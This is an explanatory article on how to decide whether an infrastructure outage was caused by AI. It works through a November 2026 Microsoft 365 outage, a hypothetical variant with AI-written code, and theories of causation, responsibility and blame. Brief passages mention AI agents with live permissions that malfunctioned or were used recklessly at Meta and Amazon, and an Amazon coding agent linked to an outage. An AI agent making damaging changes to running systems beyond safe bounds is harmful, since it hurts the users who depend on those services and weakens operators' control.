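# Deciding when an infrastructure failure was caused by AI

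## How one outage comes to have many causes, and where AI can enter

An infrastructure failure, or outage, occurs when a system that many people depend on, such as a power grid, a payment network or a cloud email service, stops working or works badly. Large outages seldom have one cause. Investigators usually find an old fault that nobody had noticed, some ordinary events that coincided, and safeguards that failed to contain the damage. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now often involved, because companies use it to write software, operate it and search it for flaws. People disagree about when to call such an outage "caused by AI", and the answer affects what companies repair and what regulators count as an AI incident.

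### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a package of office services that includes email, the chat and meeting program Teams, file storage and the AI assistant Copilot. Much of it failed around the world from 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November 2026 until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's final report by the consultancy 365Fanatic. Reuters reported in *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) that the outage affected the governments of Australia, Japan and the United States, among other customers, caused delays at trading firms and disrupted airlines' communications. The head of the responsible division told staff that so many customers had never been without email for so long.

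The chain starts in July, when Microsoft updated the Windows software on the servers it calls its networking gateway. Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, and to many other Microsoft 365 services pass through these servers. The update was meant to fix an earlier problem, but it introduced a new defect. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes at length from the preliminary report that Microsoft gave its customers on 15 November. According to that report, the update spread across the world over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without visible harm. A fault that goes unnoticed in a system until other conditions expose it is called a latent defect.

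The defect led to lock contention. When several processes on one machine need the same resource, each locks it while using it and the others wait. If enough of them are waiting, the waiting itself uses up the machine's capacity. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the contention exhausted a server's processor and memory, and that it was worse on newer machines with more cores (the units of a processor that work in parallel). Microsoft's load tests had passed, but they were run on weaker machines with fewer cores and with a different mix of traffic from the real one.

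On 11 November, the day before the outage, nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service. Microsoft attributed this to "an unrelated issue from the previous day" in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final account of 20 November, the *Post Incident Report* (2026). Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who publicly explained the outage, wrote that the gateway had spare capacity and that the reduction "had no impact on its own". Spiker (2026) quotes his post at length in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*.

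Then, about 15 hours before the outage, Teams switched from an alternative gateway to the primary one, which also carried Exchange Online. Microsoft treats such a switch, called a failover, as a normal way to keep a service running. This one increased the load on the primary gateway and changed the pattern of traffic, and isolated servers in some regions began to fail in the hours before the outage.

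The missing capacity, the Teams traffic and the defect were all contributing factors, meaning that each helped bring the outage about, whether or not anyone would call it a cause. The trigger is the last event that set an outage off. Here, people in North America started their working day, and traffic rose to its usual peak. (Microsoft uses the word more widely, for the combination of all three conditions.) In an outage of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, on 29 October 2025, the trigger was a mistaken configuration change. Boston University's *Microsoft 365 (Azure) Service Degraded* (2025), a notice to the university's users, calls that change "the trigger event". Unlike the normal morning rise in traffic, it was an obvious thing to correct.

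A cascading failure followed, in which the loss of some parts overloads the parts still working. When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management moved its users to healthy servers, as it should. Those servers had the same defect and now carried more load, so they stopped too. If *N* servers share a total load *L* evenly, each carries *L*/*N*. If a fraction *f* of them drops out and the total load stays the same, each remaining server carries *L*/(*N*(1 − *f*)). With 14% gone, that is about 16% more than before, which Microsoft's spare capacity could absorb. With 80% gone, it is five times as much, and more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Real traffic spreads less evenly, but losing servers still increases the load on the rest.

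The failure should have stayed in one region, because Microsoft divides its infrastructure into units with gaps between them. But the gaps "did not stop the cascading failure" because of what the preliminary report called "a separate issue". Engineers also needed until about 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to establish that the high load on the servers came from the loss of so many other servers, not from a general rise in traffic.

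The outage lasted a day for reasons partly different from those that started it. Waiting traffic swamped each server as soon as it restarted. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the old code. They began installing it in batches at 07:20 UTC on Friday, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), an account based on the preliminary report. Teams and the file services recovered earlier because they could move to other infrastructure, while Exchange Online was too large to move.

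The people doing the repair were also confused. Internal memos reviewed by Reuters describe more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, with diagnostic data scattered over separate tracking systems. George Gerchow, a security executive interviewed in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026), called this "a people and process problem" that stretched a bug's disruption from hours to a full day.

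### Counting the causes

Accounts of the outage count its causes differently. Microsoft's preliminary report named "three main factors": the defect, the Teams traffic and the missing capacity. Its final report treated the defect separately and listed three conditions that exposed it, including peak traffic, which had previously been part of the background. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists a different three: the bug, the reduced capacity and the failed containment system. One could add the load tests on weak hardware, or the habit of accepting failures, which Lamanna described to colleagues when he said that the affected component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures".

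These lists mostly agree about what happened on the day but differ in what their makers took for granted. Microsoft wrote that the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect, which is a reason to put the defect first. Yet the defect alone had done no visible harm for more than three months. Someone whose job is to prevent the next outage might care more about the regional barriers, since those would matter for any defect, including undiscovered ones. A list of causes therefore reflects some choices by its makers, even before anyone considers the role of AI.

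### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

People who ask what was behind an outage may be asking about causes, responsibility, blame or legal liability. For example, a driver parks a van on a slope, a brake cable fitted by a garage snaps, and the van rolls down the hill at night and breaks a shop window. The parking and the cable both made a difference to the outcome, so both are causes. Responsibility is how much of the outcome one assigns to each, and most people would assign more to the garage than to a driver who parked legally. Blame depends on whether someone deserves reproach. The mechanic does if they knew the cable was worn, but perhaps nobody does if the cable was new and had an invisible flaw. Legal liability determines who has to pay, which may be the van's owner even if the owner had no part in what happened.

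The Microsoft outage shows that people can start pursuing liability well before the cause is settled. On 13 November, Microsoft was still giving an explanation of the failure that it would soon replace. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Outage* that the distributor TD Synnex was by then already collecting evidence from its partners for service credit claims. Service credits are compensation under the contract when a service falls below a promised level. The partners had to document the disruption, and Microsoft decides which claims qualify and how much each is worth.

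AI complicates the question of who is to blame for an outage more than the question of what caused it. A faulty brake cable can cause a crash even though nobody would blame the cable, and a line of code can likewise cause an outage, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Calling AI a cause of an outage does not by itself excuse or blame the people who deployed it.

### Where AI can enter the chain

An AI component is any AI system, or any output of one, that has a place in the chain of events leading to an outage. It can come in at several points:

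- As an agent with live permissions, it changes or deletes things in a running system. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, mentions critical incidents at Meta and Amazon after an AI agent malfunctioned or people used one recklessly.
- As an author of code or configuration, it writes the change that later fails.
- As a model inside a service, it makes decisions that the service relies on, such as which requests to block, and gets them wrong.
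- As a finder of flaws, it turns up bugs that people then have to fix, and one of the fixes breaks something.
- As a source of load or haste, it sends more traffic than a system was built for, or speeds up work until checks fall behind.
- As an attacker's tool, it helps someone break in or cause damage on purpose.

AI's role as a finder of flaws differs from its other roles because the AI may have done its work perfectly. The bug was real, and a human repair caused the harm. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) reported the Microsoft chief executive's warning that bugs found with AI will make outages more likely. The roles also overlap. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026), published during the outage, raised the concern that AI agents write code faster than engineers can review or understand it, which involves both authorship and haste.

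Some connections with AI fall outside the list. The outage stopped Copilot from working for most users on 12 November, but Copilot's failure did not help cause the outage. Gongloff (2026), in the opinion column *Microsoft discovers AI can’t keep the email going*, connected the outage with Microsoft's AI layoffs. On that view, AI played a part through a staffing decision, even if no AI system touched the gateway. The list may also grow, because Microsoft plans to have AI agents help engineers diagnose failures more quickly. An agent that directed engineers to the wrong fault could prolong an outage it did not start.

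### What Microsoft said about AI

Microsoft has twice denied, in different words, that AI was behind the outage. It first did so on 13 November, while service was still returning, in a post on X that called the incident "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", as Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* and Millward both reported. Microsoft made this broad denial before it had settled on what went wrong. The same post blamed an earlier "network capacity upgrade", but two days later the company gave its customers the account that includes the July update.

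The second denial, in the final report, is narrower: "This change was not caused by AI tooling." It follows two statements about cyberattacks and malicious activity that mention no change, so a reader has to infer that Microsoft means the July update. If so, the company is denying that AI wrote the defect. How much the denial covers depends on what counts as "caused". An engineer might have accepted a few lines from a coding assistant and rewritten them, and it is unclear whether the denial rules that out. It also doesn't address how Microsoft learned of the earlier problem that the July update was meant to fix, which an AI tool could have found.

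None of this is evidence that AI played a part. Read literally, the first denial covers all of these possibilities, and Reuters, which had internal memos, reported nothing that contradicts it. Microsoft sells AI agents and so has an interest in the answer, but being caught in a false statement in a formal report to its customers would seriously harm the company. The reasonable reading for now is that the outage had at least six contributing factors and that AI was not among them.

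### A variant in which AI wrote the July change

This would be a hard case if one fact were different and an AI model had written the July change. That scenario is hypothetical and contradicts what Microsoft has said. It is used here only to compare how the different views of causation apply to the same facts.

In the variant, an engineer describes the earlier gateway problem to a coding model, and the model writes the fix, including the defect. A second engineer reviews and approves the code. It passes the same load tests on the same weak hardware, rolls out worldwide over the same weeks, and runs without apparent trouble until November. The rest happens as it did in the real outage, with the same missing capacity, Teams failover, North American morning and failed barriers. No AI system does anything on the day of the outage. The variant deliberately leaves open whether a human engineer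 with the same task would have made the same mistake.

Two people can agree on every event in this story and still disagree about whether AI caused the outage. On the counterfactual view, AI caused the outage if it would not have happened without the AI. On the root-cause view, the cause is the factor that most needs correcting, which may well be the load tests, in which case the AI was incidental. People who understand accidents as failures of control ask why Microsoft's safeguards, from code review to the regional barriers, let one unsafe change take down most of the gateway, regardless of who wrote the change. Others hold that a single outage cannot show what AI contributed, and that we have to compare how often outages happen with and without AI. On the involvement view, it is enough that a model wrote the change, because that means AI had a part in the outage.

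## The view that AI is a cause if the outage would not have happened without it

Under what lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause of an outage if the outage would not have happened without it, all else being the same. In the variant where an AI model wrote the July change, the model's output was a cause by this test because it included the defect. According to Microsoft, the other conditions would have caused no disruption without the defect, so email would have kept working on 12 November.

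This test has several advantages. Its answer doesn't change because the model wrote the code four months earlier, a person approved it, and no AI system touched a live server. The test applies to a model's code exactly as it does to an engineer's, so AI is neither excused for being a tool nor given extra attention for being new. But-for causes are also useful to identify, because removing any one of them would have prevented the outage.

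"Without the AI" could mean that an engineer wrote the fix, possibly with the same mistake, or that nobody fixed the earlier problem. A later section compares these baselines. Until then, removing the AI's change means that the gateway runs code without the defect.

### Lewis's account of what would have happened

In *Causation* (1973), the American philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on claims about what would have happened. For a long time few philosophers had wanted to do this, because such claims sound like guesswork. Lewis started from a remark by David Hume, who had defined a cause as something regularly followed by its effect. Hume then added, as if it were the same idea, that without the cause the effect "never had existed". Lewis thought this second idea was different and more promising.

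Lewis compared possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. On his account, "if the defect had been absent, there would have been no outage" is true if some world with neither the defect nor the outage is more similar to ours than any world that lacks the defect but has the outage anyway. The most similar world without the defect has the same maintenance, the same Teams traffic and the same Thursday morning, and differs in a few lines of code. A world where Microsoft never offered email also lacks the defect, but it is too different from ours to matter.

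Lewis also held the past fixed when imagining the cause absent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. This rules out arguing that the defect would have been absent only if the coding model had been better, in which case the rest of the gateway would have been better too. Lewis admitted that closeness between possible worlds is vague, and that this makes causation vague too. For processes that involve chance, he later asked whether the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. The statistical view applies a similar test to AI.

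### Why-Because Analysis

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University in Germany, made Lewis's test part of a procedure for accident investigators, Why-Because Analysis. In *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, Ladkin sets out the steps:

1. List the facts that may have contributed to the accident. An accident report typically yields between 20 and 150.
2. Decide which event on the list is the accident itself.
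3. Find the factors that led to it directly.
4. Draw the accident and these factors as boxes, with an arrow from each factor to its effect.
5. Work backwards through the remaining facts, adding each one where it belongs and testing the arrows.
6. Refine the list and the graph, and record the reasons for every decision.

To test an arrow from *A* to *B*, the investigators suppose that *A* had not occurred and everything else had stayed the same. *A* is a "necessary causal factor" of *B* if *B* would then not have occurred, but not if *B* still could have. They apply the test to one small step at a time, which is easier than asking about a whole chain.

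Ladkin's example is the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The plane landed fast in a thunderstorm, and none of its braking systems worked for nine seconds after touchdown. It ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank, and the first officer and a passenger died. Some causal links in the crash are easy to test. For example, if the plane had not hit the bank, the first officer would almost certainly not have been thrown against the inside of the cockpit.

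The test is harder to apply to the death of the passenger, who lay unconscious with broken bones and inhaled carbon monoxide from the fire. Removing the gas means imagining no serious fire, which means a milder impact, and so perhaps a slower landing and no accident at all. Ladkin concluded that this imagined world was too different from the real one for the test to give an answer, and relied on the pathologist instead. The same difficulty limits which questions investigators can ask about AI. They can reasonably imagine the gateway without a few lines of code, but they can hardly say what Microsoft's systems would look like if nobody there had ever used a coding model.

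A second test, described in Bielefeld University's *Why-Because Analysis*, checks whether the list of causes is complete by asking whether the effect necessarily occurs if all of them are present. This kind of check can find gaps. Ladkin and Loer, in *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, found that the official "probable cause" of the 1979 crash of a DC-10 in Chicago omitted something contained in the body of the same report, and that the omission affected the public discussion of the crash. A formal proof procedure can check a whole graph, though according to RVS, the Bielefeld group behind the method, most users don't feel the need for it.

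For the variant, the accident is that users cannot reach Exchange Online, and the direct factor is that most gateway servers stopped responding. They stopped because of lock contention and load, and the lock contention came from the defect, which was there because the model wrote it and a reviewer approved it. Each of these links passes the counterfactual test, so an unbroken causal path leads from the model's output to the outage. However, the explanation does not yet pass the completeness test. The defect, the missing capacity, the Teams traffic and the morning peak explain why some servers failed, but explaining why most of them did also requires the automatic rerouting of traffic and the failure of the regional barriers.

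### The outage as an equation

A structural causal model expresses such a graph as variables and equations, so that one can compute what would have happened otherwise. A very small model of the variant has four factors, each with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not: the AI-written defect *D*, the maintenance *M*, the Teams shift *T* and the peak load *P*. The outage *O* depends on them as follows:

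*O* = *D* AND *M* AND *T* AND *P*

All four factors were 1 on the day, so *O* was 1. The but-for test involves setting one factor to 0, leaving the others at 1 and computing *O* again. *O* becomes 0 whichever factor is changed, so all four are but-for causes, the morning peak as much as the AI's defect.

The equation simplifies Microsoft's report. Microsoft did not state that the defect would have been harmless with only two of the three conditions, and some servers were already failing before the morning peak. Load is also a matter of degree, but in the model it is either present or absent. The equation covers only 12 November, and the defect might have brought the gateway down on some other busy day.

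### When two faults are each enough

Now suppose two bad changes went into the gateway in July. An AI wrote one, which causes lock contention. An engineer wrote the other, which slowly uses up the servers' memory. Under November's conditions, either one alone is enough to bring the gateway down, and suppose both do so at the same moment. Given those conditions, *O* = *A* OR *E*, where *A* is the AI's change and *E* is the engineer's.

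If either the AI's change or the engineer's had been removed on its own, the outage would still have happened, so the but-for test gives the strange result that neither change is a cause. The seller of the coding model and the engineer could each truthfully say that removing their change would not have prevented the outage. Ladkin had the same problem with the Warsaw crash, where both the impact and the fire damaged the aircraft. He advises recognising such cases in advance, expecting the test to fail and establishing the causes in another way.

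A different problem arises if the AI's change takes effect first. Suppose the lock contention freezes the servers at 16:20, ten minutes before the memory fault would have frozen them. Most people would say that the AI's change caused this outage and the engineer's did not. But the AI's change still fails the but-for test, because without it the outage would have started at 16:30 anyway.

If an outage starting at 16:30 would have been a different outage, then anything that shifts the timing of an outage is one of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poison that works more slowly on a full stomach. If a death at a different time would have been a different death, the victim's dinner is one of its causes. Lewis rejected this defence of the view for that reason.

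Lewis's own solution was to say that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each depends on the one before. This works if the AI's change stopped the engineer's early on, for instance because the deployment system rejected the engineer's change for editing the same file. The lock contention in November then depended on the AI's change, and the outage depended on the lock contention, because the engineer's change had been stopped long before. The AI's change therefore counts as a cause, even though the outage would have happened without it. But the solution fails if both changes are live. If the lock contention were removed at any point before 16:20, the memory fault would still bring the gateway down, so no intermediate step completes a chain from the AI's change to the outage. Lewis revised his theory twice to handle such cases, and critics found problems with his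 last version as well.

### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

Lawyers have their own solution, the NESS test, which the American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that Wright built on work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J. L. Mackie. A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* describes such a condition as "necessary for the sufficiency of a sufficient set", which means it can pass even if the outcome could have happened without it.

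In the case of the two simultaneous faults, the AI's change and November's conditions form a set that is enough for an outage without the engineer's change. November's conditions alone are not enough, so the AI's change is a cause. The same reasoning makes the engineer's change a cause too.

The test's result is less clear when the AI's change takes effect first, because the engineer's change and November's conditions also look like a sufficient set. Lewis raised this objection in 1973 against theories of much the same form, writing that they tend to confuse real causes with backups that never took effect. The best answer is to list every condition in the set. The memory fault can only take down servers that are still running at 16:30, and these had already stopped, so the engineer's set lacked a condition and was never sufficient. Wright's insistence on laws of nature and how they played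 out in the specific situation supports this answer. However, investigators using this approach need to know in detail how each fault works, while for the but-for test they only need to know the result.

*Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) reports that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly do so once they know of it. Wright is describing the success of his own test, however, and the article on Scots law still had to argue that Scottish courts should consider it. He also separates causation from liability, so an AI supplier whose code was a NESS cause would not automatically have to pay. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) points out that, in law, it is specifically the wrongful aspect of someone's conduct that must have caused the injury. In the variant, that aspect might be approving the code after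 tests on weak machines, rather than merely using a model.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made the idea of cause precise for structural causal models. They published a first definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out both, together with a third version. All of them have three clauses, AC1 to AC3, and differ only in AC2:

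- **AC1:** The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2:** Changing the cause would have prevented the outcome, at least under certain imagined circumstances. The versions differ in which circumstances one may imagine.
- **AC3:** The cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette started a fire, then "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" is not the cause.

If the but-for test identifies a single factor as a cause, all three versions agree. They go further in cases where the test fails.

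In the 2001 version, AC2 has two parts. Part (a) lets the investigator set other variables to values they did not actually have, then requires that the outcome depend on the suspected cause. With two simultaneous faults, the investigator can suppose that the engineer's change was never made. The outage then depends on the AI's change, so the AI's change is a cause. The same reasoning shows that the engineer's change is also a cause.

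Part (b) is there to stop this freedom from going too far. With the suspected cause in place, the outcome must still happen under the imagined circumstances, even if one resets any of the variables on the path from cause to outcome to their real values. To see the effect, let the AI's fault strike first and add two variables, *F* for "the AI's fault strikes" and *G* for "the engineer's fault strikes":

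*F* = *A*; *G* = *E* AND NOT *F*; *O* = *F* OR *G*

*F* was actually 1 and *G* was 0. Without the AI's change, the outage depends on the engineer's change, so part (a) holds for the engineer's change. But when *G* is reset to its real value of 0, the outage does not happen even with the engineer's change present, so part (b) fails. The test therefore correctly finds that the engineer's change is not a cause, whereas the AI's change passes both parts.

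The 2005 version responded to a counterexample about guns, which can be restated for software. Suppose an AI wrote a faulty module that nobody ever switched on, and an engineer's unrelated mistake brought down the service. Under the 2001 version, the unused module is a cause of the outage, because one may imagine both that someone had switched it on and that the engineer had made no mistake. The 2005 version requires that the outage still happen if only some of these imagined changes are made. If only the engineer's mistake is removed, the module is still off and the service works, so the module is not a cause. This matters for any company whose systems contain a lot of unused AI-written code.

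In Halpern's simpler 2015 version, the investigator may no longer set other variables to different values, but may hold some of them at their actual values. If the AI's fault strikes first, the investigator holds *G* at its actual value of 0 and removes the AI's change. No outage occurs, so the AI's change is a cause. The engineer's change does not qualify as a cause, whichever variables are held fixed.

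The 2015 version gives a new answer when two faults occur simultaneously. Removing the AI's change while leaving the engineer's in place would not prevent the outage, so the AI's change alone is not a cause. Only removing both changes would prevent it, so the cause is the two changes together, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often these parts. The distinction is useful in an investigation because, if the AI's change was only part of a cause, correcting it alone would not have prevented the outage. But even when the AI's change is a cause on its own, correcting it may not prevent the outage. In the case where the AI's fault strikes first, for example, correcting the change would only have delayed the outage by ten minutes.

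Halpern's example of two companies polluting a river can be adapted to AI traffic. Suppose AI agents add 100 units of traffic to a gateway and office workers add 60. If the gateway fails at 120 units, both are but-for causes. If it fails at 50, neither is a cause alone under the 2015 version, but the two together are. If it fails at 80, only the agents are a cause, because the gateway would still have failed without the office workers' traffic but not without the agents'. Under the older versions, the office workers can also be a cause at 80 if the agents could have sent, say, 40 units.

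All these answers depend on which variables the investigator includes. Suppose the model of the two simultaneous faults gains three variables, which record whether the outage came from the AI's fault alone, the engineer's alone or both. Each change is then a full cause in the 2015 version. If the investigator instead adds only a variable for "the engineer's fault strikes without the AI's", the AI's change becomes the sole cause, because the equations are then the same as in the case where the AI's fault struck first. Halpern considers this dependence a strength, since the choice of variables expresses what the investigator cares about. But an investigator who asks only whether the AI caused the outage can build a model in which it is the sole cause. Readers of such an analysis should want evidence for each variable, such as server logs showing which fault struck first.

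Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that one can only show that it is useful. The lawyers' approach and this one mostly agree, which is some reassurance. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) compares an earlier Halpern-Pearl definition with one based on the NESS test and gives conditions under which they are equivalent. All of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet these conditions.

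### Degrees of responsibility and blame

People often want to know how much of an outage was due to AI, not only whether AI was a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that factor. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the winner's six voters has responsibility 1, because any of them could have changed the result by switching. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch before another voter's switch could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

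In the four-factor model, the outage already depends on each factor, so *k* is 0 and each has responsibility 1. These numbers add up to 4, so they are not shares of a whole. With two simultaneous faults, the outage depends on the AI's change only if the engineer's is removed first, and vice versa, so each has responsibility 1/2. A third such fault would lower each one's responsibility to 1/3.

The measure is also useful in designing systems, because a component with responsibility 1 has no backup. If three gateways carry email and any one of them is enough, each has responsibility 1/3 for the email working, and the service can lose two of them.

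If the AI's fault strikes first, the engineer's change has responsibility 0. The AI's change has responsibility 1 if one accepts an imagined case where it is removed and the memory fault, though live, somehow does not strike. Chockler and Halpern suggest that one may want to exclude such cases as unreasonable, since the memory fault was supposed to be enough to cause the outage on its own. If they are excluded, the AI's change has responsibility 1/2.

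Their degree of blame takes into account what a person knew. It is the expected responsibility of an action across the situations the person considered possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the engineer who approved the AI's change thought it 98% likely that the code was sound, 1% likely that it had a defect that would cause an outage by itself, and 1% likely that it had such a defect alongside another fault that was also sufficient. The engineer's degree of blame for approving it is 0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.015. But one can also calculate blame from what the engineer should have known. If the engineer should have insisted on a test on machines with more cores, and that test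 would have revealed the defect, the figure could be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its documented side effects, and expect the lawyers in such a case to argue over this difference.

This notion of blame is narrower than the everyday one. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter morally. A degree of blame of 0.015 means that the engineer had little reason to expect an outage, but it is not enough to decide whether they deserve reproach.

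### Dividing the outage into shares

Someone who has to divide a compensation bill needs numbers that add up to one, which degrees of responsibility do not. A common solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. Imagine the factors arriving one at a time in random order, and give full credit for the outage to the factor whose arrival makes it happen. A factor's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the credit. As a formula, factor *i* out of *n* factors receives

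φ*ᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of other factors, |*S*| is the number of factors in the set, and *v* is 1 if a set produces an outage and 0 if it does not. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a few plausible requirements. The shares add up to the whole, interchangeable factors get equal shares, a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares for two combined problems are the sums of the shares for each.

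When the outage needs all four factors, the one added last gets the credit. Each factor is last in a quarter of the possible orders, so the AI's share is 1/4. When two faults occur simultaneously and either alone would cause the outage, the one added first gets the credit, so each has a share of 1/2.

| Model of the outage | Responsibility of the AI's change | Shapley share of the AI's change |
|---|---|---|
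| AI's defect and three conditions, all necessary | 1 | 1/4 |
| The same, with rerouting as a fifth necessary factor | 1 | 1/5 |
| Two simultaneous faults, with the conditions taken for granted | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two simultaneous faults and three necessary conditions | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| AI's fault strikes first, with the conditions taken for granted | 1 or 1/2 | 1/2 |

The table shows how much the Shapley share depends on the list of factors. The completeness test gave a good reason to add rerouting, but adding it reduces the AI's share from 1/4 to 1/5, even though nothing about the outage or the AI's code has changed. In the variant, the AI's share would similarly fall from 1/3 under Microsoft's preliminary report, which named three main factors, to 1/4 under its final report, which named four. A company that wanted AI to look less important could describe the other factors in more detail.

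The share of 1/20 is even stranger. Two faults and three conditions can be arranged in 120 orders, and the AI's change gets the credit only in the 6 where it comes after all three conditions and before the engineer's change. Adding the engineer's bad change therefore cuts the AI's share from 1/4 to 1/20 and raises the share of the planned maintenance from 1/4 to 3/10. The arithmetic is correct, because either fault was enough without the other while the maintenance was necessary, but hardly anyone would accept these shares as a basis for dividing the bill for the outage.

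If the AI's fault happens first, the Shapley shares are still 1/2 each, because they depend only on which sets of factors would produce an outage, not on which fault actually did. The degree of responsibility handles this case better, and adding further necessary factors doesn't change it. But it gives the AI's defect and the morning peak the same score of 1. When a report attributes a percentage of an outage to AI, readers need to know the full list of factors and the rule for dividing the outage between them.

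### Does this make everything a cause?

Under the but-for test, the morning peak also caused the outage, as did Microsoft's decision to sell email and the fact that no engineer at a rival company noticed the defect and called Microsoft. If all of these are causes, saying that AI was one too seems to tell us little.

Lewis accepted the long list of causes that this view produces. He wrote that people pick out "the" cause because it is unusual, because someone could have controlled it, or just because they want to talk about it, and that he had nothing to say about "these principles of invidious discrimination". In his view, causes that nobody would mention are still causes, even if there is no point in mentioning them. His position is consistent, and it is enough to decide whether AI belongs on the list, but it doesn't help an investigator decide which cause to put first.

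In a standard example, a gardener fails to water someone's flowers while the owner is on holiday, and the flowers die. They would have survived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen had. Most people count only the gardener's failure as a cause, because watering the flowers was the gardener's job. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore add to the equations a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. Showing that a factor made a difference requires imagining a situation without it. If that situation is less normal than what really happened, the factor does not count as a cause. The more normal the imagined situation is, the more strongly the factor counts.

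In the four-factor model, this ranking separates factors that were equal on all the earlier measures. The defect ranks high because without it the gateway's code works as intended, which is more normal than what happened. Without the morning peak, much of North America does not start work on an ordinary Thursday, which is less normal than what happened, so the peak is excluded. The maintenance and the Teams shift rank in between because Microsoft treats both as routine. Microsoft made the same kind of judgement informally when it described the other three conditions as within normal operating limits and put the defect first.

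The reply answers the objection but weakens the view's claim to be objective. Two people can agree on every equation and still disagree about the causes because they have different ideas of what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock consider this an advantage, since it explains disagreements that really occur. Whether AI counts as a cause can therefore depend on custom, and on whether "normal" means usual or proper. At a company where models write most of the code, it is usual for a model to have written the July change, so an investigator may list the defect as a cause without mentioning that a model wrote it. Someone who believes that no model should write gateway code without stricter review would still find the model's authorship abnormal and would list the AI among the main causes.

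## The view that the root cause lies elsewhere and the AI was incidental

After an outage, a company has to decide which of the many but-for causes to correct. On the root-cause view, the cause is the factor that sensible investigators would stop at and propose to correct. AI can therefore be a but-for cause and still be incidental, if correcting something else would do more to prevent the next outage. Amazon took this position in 2026, after reporters linked its coding agent Kiro to an outage at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

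### How investigators look for a root cause

Investigators usually start by arranging logs, alarms, messages and software changes in a timeline. This rules out any supposed cause that came after its effect and often reveals a delay that needs its own explanation. On 16 July 2026, for example, a faulty configuration change at AWS corrupted the data used to calculate customers' estimated bills. One customer with 19 cents of charges received an estimate of $2.5 billion, as Dina reported in *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (2026). According to AWS's timeline, as retold in Heaton's *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it* (2026), alarms detected the error within eight minutes but neither stopped the billing process nor alerted the engineers, who began investigating about four and a half hours later, after customers complained. An investigator therefore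 has to explain both the faulty change and the ineffective alarms.

The next step is often the "five whys", which Taiichi Ohno made famous at the carmaker Toyota. Investigators ask why the failure happened, then ask why about each answer, with five as a rule of thumb for how many times to ask. In Ohno's example, a machine stops because an overload blew its fuse. The overload happened because the bearing had too little oil, and the bearing had too little oil because the oil pump was not pumping enough. The pump's shaft had worn down because there was no strainer to keep out metal scraps, and the worn shaft weakened the pumping. Someone who stops at the first answer will replace the fuse, and the machine will soon stop again, whereas the last answer leads to fitting a strainer.

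The five whys method follows one answer to each question, although most of the questions have several true answers. A fault tree includes the other answers too. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The failure is at the top of the tree, and engineers trace its causes downwards through AND gates, which require every input, and OR gates, which require only one. They then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic faults that produce the failure. Removing a fault that appears in every cut set blocks every route to the failure.

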